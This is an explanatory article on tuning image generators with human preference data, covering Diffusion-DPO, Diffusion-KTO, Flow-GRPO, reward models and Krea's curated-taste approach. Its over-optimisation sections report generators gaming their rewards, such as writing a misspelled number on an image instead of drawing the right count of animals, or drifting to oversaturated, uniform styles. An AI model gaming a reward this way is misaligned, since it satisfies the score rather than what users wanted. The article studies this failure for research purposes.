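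People vote on finished images, but the loss applies each vote equally to every denoising step. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that the implied reward is much smaller in the early steps, where the composition takes shape, than in the later ones, which settle texture. This makes the early steps harder to learn from. When they sampled early steps more often, gave them more weight and let the reference model change by a limited amount, the tuned model's average win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five automatic scores rose from 69% to 79%. When they instead replaced the reference model with the current model every 32 training steps, without such a limit, the generator could no longer make plausible images.

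### One pair, worked through

Suppose the scale factor is 2000 and the reference model's error is 0.100 on both images of a pair. The table shows the loss for four possible states of the network being trained.

| Error on winner | Error on loser | Value in square brackets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.099 | 0.101 | −0.002 | 0.018 |
| 0.098 | 0.100 | −0.002 | 0.018 |
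| 0.101 | 0.103 | −0.002 | 0.018 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the network is a copy of the reference model and the implied probability that the rater prefers the winner is 50%. In the second row, the winner's error has fallen by 0.001 and the loser's has risen by 0.001, each a change of 1%. The bracket is −0.001 − 0.001 = −0.002, and multiplying it by the scale factor gives 4. Since $\sigma(4)$ is 0.982, the implied probability rises to 98%.

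The scale factor also keeps the generator near the reference model in this way. With a factor of 200, the same errors would give a loss of 0.51, and training would push the generator much further from it before the loss became small.

In the last row, the network fits both images worse than the reference model does. The loss is still 0.018, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes.

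### When both images become less likely

This last case is common in practice. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked both errors while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap between the errors widened as intended, but both errors rose, and image quality could deteriorate as training went on.

The cause lies in how much the two images have in common. They share a prompt and often a generator, so a change to the network that worsens its estimates for the loser tends to worsen them for the winner too. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors, meaning the directions in which small changes to the network would increase each error fastest. A training step moves against $g_w$ and along $g_l$. To a first approximation, the winner's error changes in proportion to

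$$-\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the loser, which standard Diffusion-DPO sets to 1. If $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, then $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 2$, so the winner's error goes up. Any $\lambda$ of 0.5 or less would prevent that. Fu and colleagues recalculate the largest safe $\lambda$ at every step and scale the loser's gradient accordingly. Computing the full gradients would cost too much, so they use the gradients at the network's output plus a safety margin, which makes the guarantee approximate.

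Language models have the same problem. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply reduced the likelihood of both the preferred and the rejected answers, even on test data, and identified similarity between the two answers as an important factor.

A generator's probabilities always add up to 1, so if both images in a pair become less likely, something else becomes more likely, and the votes don't influence what that is. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) illustrates this with a toy problem in which all the data lie on two semicircles and every point on the right one beats every point on the left one. After DPO training, many of the model's samples fell in areas with no data rather than on the right semicircle.

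In 2026 Lee and colleagues, the developers of Krea 2, reported a similar drift in their large commercial model. With several mixtures of preference data, the model widened the gap between winner and loser by making both images less likely at different rates. Late in training this produced high-frequency artefacts (spurious fine detail). They note that lowering both likelihoods is fine if both images are worse than what the model already makes, but does damage when the winner is an image the model ought to keep. Their altered loss, STPO, adds a second training error and modifies the DPO formula to limit the drift. They give no equations, so outsiders can't compare it with Fu and colleagues' method.

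*Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) argues that DPO assumes preference pairs typical of the model's own output, whereas Diffusion-DPO took its pairs from an outside dataset. Krea's team made sure most of their synthetic pairs contained at least one image from the model being trained.

### The original experiment

Wallace and colleagues mainly used Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 (SDXL), and also released a tuned version of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained on Pick-a-Pic's votes but left out the ties, which made up about 12% of the total. *ToPO* (2026), which follows the same procedure, reports 851,293 remaining pairs from 58,960 prompts. PickScore's training included the ties.

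Salesforce's blog post *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences* describes how people compared the tuned model with the original SDXL. The team generated one image with each model for each of 1,632 prompts from PartiPrompts and 800 from the HPS v2 benchmark. For each pair, five people said which image they liked better overall, which was more visually appealing and which matched the prompt better. The majority decided each comparison, and the tuned model won about two-thirds of them.

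Majority voting makes it hard to tell how many individuals preferred the tuned model. A two-thirds win rate by majority of five could arise if all five raters agreed on every pair and chose the tuned model's image in two-thirds of them. It could also arise if all pairs were equally contested and raters chose the tuned model's image only 59% of the time.

The team also compared SDXL with two closed models, again with five raters per pair:

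| Opponent | Prompts | Original SDXL's win rate | Tuned SDXL's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 5.1 | 346 | 42% | 51% |
| Meta's Emu | 200 | 39% | 46% |

With so few prompts, both results for the tuned model are consistent with an even match. The Midjourney images came from an existing collection on the website Kaggle, and Salesforce warns that the comparisons are not like-for-like. Even so, the improvement is impressive for a model trained on a public dataset of other generators' images.

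Salesforce says that training on the votes led the model to produce more faithful images, better-looking people and more "detailed exciting imagery", which the company believes a broad range of users like. When both models were given the same rough colour layout to turn into a fantasy landscape, the tuned model made a much more dramatic picture than the original. One would expect this from Pick-a-Pic's voters, but someone who wanted a quiet picture would have to ask for it more insistently than before.

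### Training on the winners alone

A simpler way to use the votes is to discard the losing images and do supervised fine-tuning on the winners. If that worked as well as DPO, DPO would be unnecessary. The table shows automatic scores on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, as reported in *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Higher scores are better, but scores in different columns are not comparable.

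| Model | Training | ImageReward | PickScore | LAION aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | −0.15 | 20.66 | 5.32 |
| | Winners only | 0.33 | 20.98 | 5.53 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 0.23 | 21.23 | 5.53 |
| SDXL | None | 0.57 | 22.16 | 6.01 |
| | Winners only | 0.61 | 22.40 | 6.08 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 0.86 | 22.66 | 6.02 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, winners-only training is competitive with Diffusion-DPO. Kang and colleagues' results favor it more clearly. Averaged over five automatic scores, its images beat the original model's 77% of the time, compared with 69% for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO is well ahead on two of the three scores. In *InPO* (2025), winners-only training made SDXL worse on all four reported scores, with PickScore falling from 22.2 to 21.0.

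*Diffusion-RPO* (2024) offers a convincing explanation. Pick-a-Pic's images come largely from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, which are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but worse than the finished SDXL. Training on the winning images alone therefore improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 and makes SDXL worse. Diffusion-DPO needs only the direction from the worse image to the better one, so it can learn from two images that are both worse than the model's own output. This insensitivity to absolute quality makes old votes useful for a newer model, though it also causes the drift. Krea's team noted that when both images are worse than the model's output, it does no harm for both to become less likely.

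The automatic scores deserve some caution because PickScore was trained on the same votes as these generators. A higher PickScore partly confirms that training worked as intended, but it doesn't show that other people like the results. Zhang and colleagues also remark that the winners-only images looked poor to them despite the good scores.

### Likes and dislikes

Pairs are less common than simple reactions, such as a thumbs-up on a single picture. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, developed Diffusion-KTO to learn from these. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For each image, training maximises

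$$\sigma\left(w\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} - Q_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)\right)$$

where $w$ is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. The logarithm is the implied reward for a single denoising step. $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference point, is the average implied reward over a batch of unrelated images, or zero if that average is negative. A liked image thus has to gain more than images in general have gained, and no second image is necessary.

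The S-shaped curve also changes which images influence training most. If the model strongly contradicts a label, so that the number inside $\sigma$ is −4, Diffusion-DPO would push on such a pair at 98% of its maximum strength. The Diffusion-KTO curve is nearly flat there, so it pushes at only 7% of its own maximum, and labels that don't fit the rest have little influence.

Li and colleagues tested Diffusion-KTO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with votes from Pick-a-Pic. They counted an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison and as disliked otherwise, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. Crowdworkers compared results for 100 prompts and preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original model 75% of the time, to winners-only training 72% of the time and to Diffusion-DPO 69% of the time. The study collected 300 responses in total, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but winners-only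 training and Diffusion-DPO appear to be about equally good on this model.

Kang and colleagues were less successful when they trained Diffusion-KTO themselves. Its average win rate over the original model was 74% by automatic scores, slightly lower than that of winners-only training. In the semicircle problem, it drifted off the curve, as DPO did.

The experiment also took every label from a comparison, in which the voter had just seen an alternative, rather than from real likes. Some people like nearly everything and others almost nothing, a difference that affects thumbs-up ratings but cancels out in comparisons. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on the reactions that websites actually collect.

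### Errors and minority tastes

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of votes that go against the majority. Some are errors by raters who were careless or misunderstood the task. For example, in a pair of images for a prompt about the *Titanic* sinking into a glass of water, the recorded winner is plainly the worse picture. Other votes express a different taste. For the prompt "a human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration", the team asked 25 people to compare the two images. Of these, 18 chose the one on the left, and 7 agreed with the Pick-a-Pic voter, who had chosen the one on the right.

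To see how much such votes matter, the team reversed a random share of the labels before training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Training on the original labels raised ImageReward from −0.15 to 0.16. With 20% of the labels reversed, it rose only to 0.00, about half the gain. Random reversal simulates careless voting well, but it is a poor model of unusual taste, because people with unusual taste differ from the majority in a consistent direction.

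Their remedy, Minority-Aware Adaptive DPO, tries to detect minority votes during training. It compares several copies of the generator: the current one and running averages of its earlier states. For each pair it calculates

$$u = c \times s$$

where $c$ is the average probability that the copies assign against the recorded vote, and $s$ is the variance of their verdicts. Networks tend to learn the patterns that most labels share before they learn the exceptions, so a high $u$ suggests an exception. The pair's weight in training is then $1/(1+k_1u)$. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 the team set $k_1$ to 10, so a pair with $u = 0.1$ counts half as much as one with $u = 0$. A further term demands a wider gap on pairs where $u$ is low.

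When the team reversed 20% of the labels, reversed pairs were more common at high values of $u$, so the measure finds errors. On the original data, the method raised ImageReward on Pick-a-Pic's validation prompts to 0.43, compared with 0.16 for plain Diffusion-DPO. Choosing each label by majority vote among four automatic scores and the recorded vote gave 0.32. The gain on SDXL was smaller, from 0.87 to 0.95.

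These results are hard to interpret for votes that express a taste. Zhang and colleagues call $c$ "intra-annotator confidence" and $s$ "inter-annotator stability", but both come from copies of the generator and contain no information about annotators. A vote from someone who consistently prefers muted colours can have the same $u$ as an accidental vote. The evaluation scores also come from pooled judgements, so a model that served a minority better would tend to score worse.

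The cat-girl pair shows how down-weighting dissenting votes makes people seem more unanimous than they are. If all 25 people's votes counted equally in training, the best-fitting preference for the left image would be 72%. If the 7 dissenting votes counted half, it would be 84%. In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a loss that also concentrates on the dominant preference, but for a different reason. They say Diffusion-DPO dilutes the images by trying to cover the whole range of what people want.

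A single vote seldom shows whether the rater made an error or has an unusual taste, unless the prompt makes it clear. Showing the rater the same pair again helps, because a careless rater will often choose differently, while someone with an unusual taste will usually make the same choice. The rater's other votes help too. Suppose a person shares the majority's taste but errs at random on 10% of pairs. The chance that they go against the majority on at least five of ten similar pairs is about 1 in 600, so a record like that almost certainly reflects a taste. Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user IDs make this kind of check possible, and a later method, PPD, uses the IDs to give the generator information about whose taste to follow.

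## Flow-GRPO: training a generator to maximise a learned preference score

Diffusion-DPO learns from stored votes on images that other generators made, so it gets no feedback on the images the tuned generator produces. In reinforcement learning, the generator being tuned makes new images, and a reward model scores them in place of voters. After each round of training, the updated generator makes the next batch.

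*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) presents DDPO, the approach that later methods build on. DDPO treats denoising as a chain of decisions, each of which makes the noisy picture slightly cleaner. The reward comes only when the picture is finished.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to flow-matching models. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training that compares several answers to the same prompt.

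### Adding randomness to the sampler

In a flow-matching model, the noisy picture at time $t$ is a mixture, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, of the finished image $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$, with $t$ running from 1 down to 0. The network estimates the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, and a step of size $h$ moves the picture to $x_t - h\,v$. These steps involve no randomness, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. Reinforcement learning, however, requires trying alternatives and giving each step a probability that training can raise or lower.

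Flow-GRPO therefore replaces the step with a random one:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v - h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v\big) + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The expression in the large brackets equals the network's estimate of $x_1$, the pure noise in the picture, so each step removes more noise than the ordinary sampler would and then adds some new noise. With small steps, the extra noise removed balances the new noise added, and the range of pictures at every stage stays the same as with the ordinary sampler. Liu and colleagues saw no difference between images from the two samplers at 40 steps. Because the next picture now follows a bell curve around a known centre, its probability has a simple formula.

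Too little noise slowed learning because the images for a prompt were too similar, while too much ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed. Flow-GRPO also made training more than four times as fast by using only 10 denoising steps, instead of the 40 that the finished model uses. The images made in 10 steps had drifting colours and blurred details, but they were good enough for training because GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better than the others.

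### Comparing a group of images

For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, 24 in these experiments, and the reward model scores them. The advantage of image $i$ is its score $R_i$ relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If a group of four images has scores of 20, 21, 22 and 23, the mean is 21.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.118, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the last two images more likely and those that produced the first two less likely.

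Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the reward model's errors when a group's scores are nearly equal. Scores of 21.50, 21.51, 21.52 and 21.53 give exactly the same advantages as the first group's scores, although the Bradley–Terry rule gives the best image only a 51% chance of beating the worst, compared with 95% in the first group. When Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2, they removed or gave less weight to prompts whose images all scored about the same, along with prompts that were too easy or consistently too hard.

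Flow-GRPO gives every step in an image's chain the same advantage, so the training signal doesn't show which steps contributed to the score. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists this among the main difficulties of moving GRPO from text to images. Diffusion-DPO has a similar weakness.

### Two limits on the update

Flow-GRPO compares the probability of each step under the current network with its probability under the version that made the images:

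$$\rho = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-h}\mid x_t, y)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-h}\mid x_t, y)}$$

where $y$ is the prompt. Averaged over all images and steps, training then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the first term for the image with an advantage of 1.34 grows until the step is 10% more likely and then stays flat, so there is no gain from making the step even more likely on the evidence of one group. Black and colleagues needed a much tighter limit of 0.0001 for DDPO.

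Clipping limits how much the model can change in each round of training, but small changes can still add up over thousands of rounds. The second term, the usual penalty for distance from the reference model, limits the total change. Because each step is drawn from a bell curve, this distance is the squared difference between the two networks' velocities, multiplied by a factor that depends on the step.

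### Rewards that a program can check

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of reward, two of which need no model of human preferences. For object counts, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75. Other prompts in the same task specify colours and positions, which an object detector checks. For rendered text, the reward falls with the number of single-character corrections the text needs, so a sign reading "OPEM" instead of "OPEN" also earns 0.75.

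Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about objects, rose from 63% to 95%. Within it, accuracy at counting objects rose from 50% to 95%, and at positioning them from 24% to 99%. The same automatic checks provided both the reward and the test score, which could inflate the result, but the improvement carried over to other tests. On a separate benchmark with different objects, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54. A model trained on two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. Accuracy at rendering text in images rose from 59% to 92%.

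The next table shows what happened to general image quality, measured on a separate set of prompts. DeQA detects distortions and damaged textures.

| Reward in training | Penalty for leaving the reference model | Result on the trained task | DeQA | LAION aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
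| Objects | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Rendered text | No | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Rendered text | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the generator learned to draw the right number of objects and spell text correctly just as well, but its image quality declined, because the rewards for objects and text don't measure anything else in the image. The penalty preserved most of the quality with almost no loss of accuracy, though training took longer.

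### PickScore as the reward

Training with PickScore as the reward raised the generator's average PickScore on the test prompts from 21.72 to 23.31. For two images that far apart, PickScore predicts that a user would prefer the higher-scoring one 83% of the time. This prediction comes from the same model that supplied the reward, and Liu and colleagues checked it with other automatic scores, not with human raters.

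Without the penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. The split-audience example gave reason to expect this loss of variety when the penalty is weak. Training with the penalty preserved the variety. All the quality scores in the table stayed above the original model's even without the penalty, but they don't measure variety. Each image is scored separately, so 24 copies of an attractive picture do as well as 24 different attractive pictures. Someone who dislikes the default style can no longer find an alternative by generating again if the model was trained without the penalty.

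Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with DPO. They used PickScore to choose the DPO pairs, taking the highest-scoring image in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. Flow-GRPO reached higher scores. DPO did better when the images came from a copy of the generator updated every 40 training steps than when they all came from the original generator. Both comparisons are based on the score rather than on people's judgements.

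### How over-optimisation happens

A reward model's score reflects partly how much people would like an image and partly the model's own error. Suppose all 24 images in a group are equally good and the errors are random. The top image will typically score about two standard deviations above the average by chance, and training will reinforce it. Random errors mostly cancel out over many prompts. But if the reward model slightly overrates saturated colours on every prompt, every group pushes the generator towards more saturation. The generator can end up making pictures far more saturated than any the voters saw, and the score is least reliable for those pictures.

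Black and colleagues found some extreme cases. When they rewarded images that were hard to compress, the generator eventually produced pure noise. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward was high if the description matched a prompt asking for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the requested number on the image instead of learning to count, for example putting "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Training on the LAION aesthetics predictor had a subtler effect, turning naturalistic pictures of animals into artistic drawings, which is a failure only if the user wanted a photograph.

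Instead of using a penalty, the team hand-picked the last version of each model before it deteriorated. They cited earlier research suggesting that a penalty might do no more than early stopping. Liu and colleagues disagree, because their penalised model eventually reached the same reward as the unpenalised one without losing image quality, though they still saw occasional over-optimisation on certain prompts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that early stopping prevents the collapse but does not remove its cause.

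Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, *DanceGRPO*, at about the same time, but left out the penalty by default because they noticed little difference in performance without it. However, the measures they report for images also judge one picture at a time, so a loss of variety could have gone unnoticed. They start all images for a prompt from the same noise, because separate starting noise led to over-optimisation and unstable training in their video experiments.

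Their results on FLUX, a flow-matching generator from Black Forest Labs, show that a generator's preference score can rise while its images get worse in other ways. HPS v2.1 is an updated version of HPS v2, and CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt.

| Training | HPS v2.1 | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| HPS v2.1 as the only reward | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
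| HPS v2.1 and CLIP as rewards | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training on HPS v2.1 alone gave images an unnatural, "oily" look and made FLUX worse at following prompts. Adding CLIP as a second reward reversed these declines but raised the preference score less. On the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPS v2.1 alone improved all three measures. Raising the score usually improves a weak generator's pictures because they have many real faults to fix, and fewer such gains are left in a strong generator.

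### Reward models that underrate detail

Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, a paper from the 2025 computer-vision conference ICCV, identify one reason why older reward models can hold back strong generators. Many of these models start from CLIP or from BLIP, a similar network. Ba and colleagues argue that such networks give low scores to images with rich detail that the prompt doesn't mention. They approximate the CLIP score as

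$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\cdot I(v)}}$$

where $I(t)$ is the amount of information in the text, $I(v)$ the amount in the image, and $I(v;t)$ the amount they share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. An image that shows these 4 and nothing else gets $4/\sqrt{4\times4} = 1$. An image that also has 12 units of lighting, texture and background gets $4/\sqrt{4\times16} = 0.5$, although it leaves out nothing the prompt asked for. The formula is only a rough model of what CLIP computes, but it explains the direction of the bias.

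To test this, the team took 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, had language models write richer versions, and generated a new image from each. They ranked the new image above both images in the original pair. The table shows how often several scores agreed with this ranking. ICT-HP, the team's own model, combines two scores. The first measures whether the image contains everything in the prompt, without penalising extras, and the second rates the image without reference to the prompt.

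| Accuracy (%) | Preferred original over rejected original | New image over preferred original |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPS v2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 |

The bias is clear for CLIP and for ImageReward, which builds on BLIP. It is much weaker for PickScore and HPS v2, which are at least as accurate on the new images as on the original votes. The new images came from stronger generators, and ICT-HP may have achieved its perfect result simply by learning to recognise those generators' images. It predicts the original votes less accurately than PickScore does.

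Human comparisons provide better evidence for the team's approach. The team tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with different rewards, passing the reward's gradient directly back through the generator instead of using GRPO. Ten annotators then compared images for 300 prompts. The ICT-HP version won 67% of comparisons with the original model and 71% of those with a version tuned on PickScore.

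Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard reward models put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp details and compositions centred on people. *DiT-Reward* (2026) presents a reward model built on an image generator and compares it with HPSv3, using each as the reward in Flow-GRPO. In both runs, faces and objects eventually became rigid and front-facing, invented details accumulated, and the images drifted towards a few favoured styles and followed the prompt less closely. Maerten and colleagues also found in a user study that optimising for HPSv3 made images worse.

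The two models in the *DiT-Reward* experiment were trained on the same preference data but distorted images in different ways. The paper attributes this to the networks' design and earlier training. A generator's final style can therefore include traits that voters didn't choose, and recruiting a more representative group of voters wouldn't remove them.

### Several rewards and a detector of faults

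One remedy is to combine rewards, so that an image can't do well by exploiting a weakness in just one of them. The rewards have different scales, so Xue and colleagues compute advantages separately for each reward before adding them.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that combining rewards only partly helps. Training Janus-Pro, a generator that doesn't work by denoising, with HPS as the reward led to oversaturated colours, while using an object detector led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Using both gave steadier progress, but the images were still saturated, and every combination produced structural errors such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

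The reason is that the rewards often miss structural errors. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible structural errors and the other had none. HPS scored the error-free image higher in only 53% of pairs and the LAION aesthetics predictor in 42%, where guessing would give 50%. ImageReward did better, at 68%. The team then built a detector, ArtifactReward, by using about 200 example images to automatically refine a prompt that asks a general vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. It reached 80%. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS during training raised realism on one benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Some of the aesthetic gain from HPS training therefore seems to have depended on tolerating errors.

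Krea 2 uses both remedies. In its last training stage, Lee and colleagues apply a method similar to GRPO with four rewards:

- a general aesthetic model, which they made by tuning an open vision-language model on preferences collected within the company
- a prompt-following score, which breaks each prompt into separate requirements and checks them one by one
- a score for rendered text
- a detector of artefacts and structural errors

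They added the detector after finding that rewarding only aesthetics and prompt following could produce images that looked convincing at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General vision-language models often missed these faults. The checklist for prompt following addresses a different problem. When an image gets a single overall score, its attractiveness can offset a missing object. *AutoRubric-T2I* also proposes explicit rules for this reason.

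None of these four rewards directly encourages variety, and a model can avoid every structural error while making all its pictures in one style. Lee and colleagues found this problem with Krea 2's prompt expander, a language model that rewrites a user's short prompt as a detailed description for the generator. During reinforcement learning, the expander tended to settle on one safe style that scored well. They added a reward for visual differences among images generated from the same prompt. When they reduced this reward's weight too far, the variety quickly disappeared, so they kept the reward active throughout training.

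## FLUX.1 Krea and Krea 2: curated examples and in-house raters instead of public votes

Krea was concerned about a single safe style before Krea 2. The start-up, which makes design software, worked with Black Forest Labs on FLUX.1 Krea, a text-to-image model released on July 31, 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. In an accompanying post, *Releasing Open Weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea argued that pooled votes are partly to blame for the look of so many generated images, and proposed training on images and judgements from people with a definite taste.

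### The argument against pooled taste

Krea set out to explain the "AI look": waxy skin, soft textures, heavily blurred backgrounds and bright, oversaturated colours. It thought researchers had focused on correctness, such as the number of fingers on a hand, and neglected style. They had also chosen their training images with the same few automatic scorers. Krea found that one of these, the LAION aesthetics predictor, gave higher scores to images that were bright, showed women, or had blurry backgrounds or soft textures.

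A large and varied set of judgements helps with matters that have a right answer, such as anatomy, legible text and prompt following, but Krea considered it almost harmful to mix different people's judgements of taste. It gave the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. Either person's votes alone would be enough to tune a model to that person's style, but a model tuned on the merged votes would not lean far enough towards either style to please either of them.

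According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's post, mixing tastes leads to simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a collapse in the range of colour grading. Krea therefore deliberately biased the model towards a clear artistic direction. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the model's announcement, accordingly calls it "opinionated".

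### A divided audience

Krea gave only a verbal example, but a small calculation helps in judging the argument. Suppose an audience consists of two equal groups, and a generator can work in three styles. Style A is high-fashion photography, B is minimalist drawing, and M is a tidy, pleasant style somewhere between them. The table gives the value each group puts on each style, on the Bradley–Terry scale.

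| Style | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| M | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 0 |

When M competes with A, people in group 1 choose M 38% of the time and people in group 2 choose it 97% of the time. The pooled votes favour M:

$$P(M \succ A) = \tfrac12\,[\sigma(1.5-2) + \sigma(1.5+2)] = \tfrac12\,(0.378 + 0.971) = 0.674$$

M beats B by the same margin, while A and B split the votes evenly. A reward model trained on equal numbers of votes for each pair scores M 0.73 higher than A or B. If the reference model makes the three styles equally often, ideal tuning raises M's share of the output to 51% with $\beta = 1$ and to 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$, even though M is nobody's favourite style.

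So far the example supports Krea. However, M is also the best choice for a developer who can offer only one style, since its average value is 1.5 and the others average 0. Switching everyone from M to A would raise the value for group 1 by 0.5 and lower it for group 2 by 3.5. The compromise gives people less than they could have only if the developer, or the market, can serve the two groups separately. Then group 1 gets A, group 2 gets B, and everybody has a value of 2 instead of 1.5.

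A style doesn't win votes merely by being in the middle, either. If both groups instead valued M at $m$, M's share of the votes against A would be the average of $\sigma(m-2)$ and $\sigma(m+2)$, which exceeds one half exactly when $m$ is above 0. So a compromise that both groups mildly dislike would lose to both A and B.

Pooled votes can also fail in a second way, which fits Krea's example better. If the voters see only fashion photographs and minimalist drawings, and nothing like M, the votes split 50–50. The reward model learns to score the two styles equally, even though everyone has a strong opinion about them, and tuning doesn't change the generator's mix of the two. With votes from group 1 alone, the same reward model would learn that A leads B by 4. The statistical argument for using raters who share a taste is that their votes don't cancel out, so the training signal is much stronger.

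M ranks first in the divided audience because it beats a randomly chosen rival 67% of the time, compared with 41% for A and for B. This is an instance of the Borda-count result that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call the voter's group "hidden context", meaning an influence on the votes that the data doesn't record.

In this case the Borda ranking agrees with the average values, but the two can differ. Suppose 60% of people value a glossy style 3 points more than a plain one, and the other 40% value it 6 points less. The glossy style wins 57% of the votes, although people value it 0.6 points less on average. A vote records which picture someone chose, not how much they disliked the other, so a minority that can't stand a style has hardly more influence than one that moderately dislikes it. This is a stronger objection to pooled votes than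 the one Krea made, because here following the votes would lead even a developer who can offer only one style to choose the wrong one.

### How Krea trained the 2025 model

Krea built FLUX.1 Krea on a base model that Black Forest Labs supplied for further tuning. It fine-tuned the model on images its team had picked by hand and on synthetic images from its earlier model, Krea 1. It then trained the model on its own preference data using TPO, a variant of preference optimisation, as Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* explains. Krea had found that public preference datasets tended to introduce symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions.

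Krea reported that fewer than a million well-chosen samples were enough for a strong improvement, and that more data mainly helped make the model stable and less biased. A million is only an upper limit, but not obviously a small one, since Pick-a-Pic has about 851,000 usable pairs and Emu's final set had 2,000 images. Krea's data differed from the public datasets in who chose it. One of the developers described the tuning as a compromise between a stable model that produced boring images and a more adventurous one that was less stable.

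### Krea 2's images

Krea built its next text-to-image model, Krea 2, from scratch and released it in June 2026. The company had 37 employees at the time, according to Fast Company's *Welcome to the age of the underdog AI model*. The team had spent seven months assembling a dataset and labelling it by hand, but did not disclose where the images came from.

Krea's objection to automated judgments of taste shaped its pretraining data. Lee and colleagues point out that a quality scorer may reject a blurred photograph even though motion blur and softness can be deliberate. They therefore used quality and aesthetic scores only to drop extremely poor images, never to show the model high-scoring images more often. They also saw a use for ugly images with accurate captions, because a model that has learned what a fault looks like and which words describe it can later be steered away from it.

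They did exclude AI-generated images from pretraining, using classifiers they trained to recognise them. Such images are easier for a network to learn than photographs or drawings by people, and in their experience even a small proportion biased the model's output and effectively limited its quality. Excluding them makes the new model less likely to reproduce the look of older generators.

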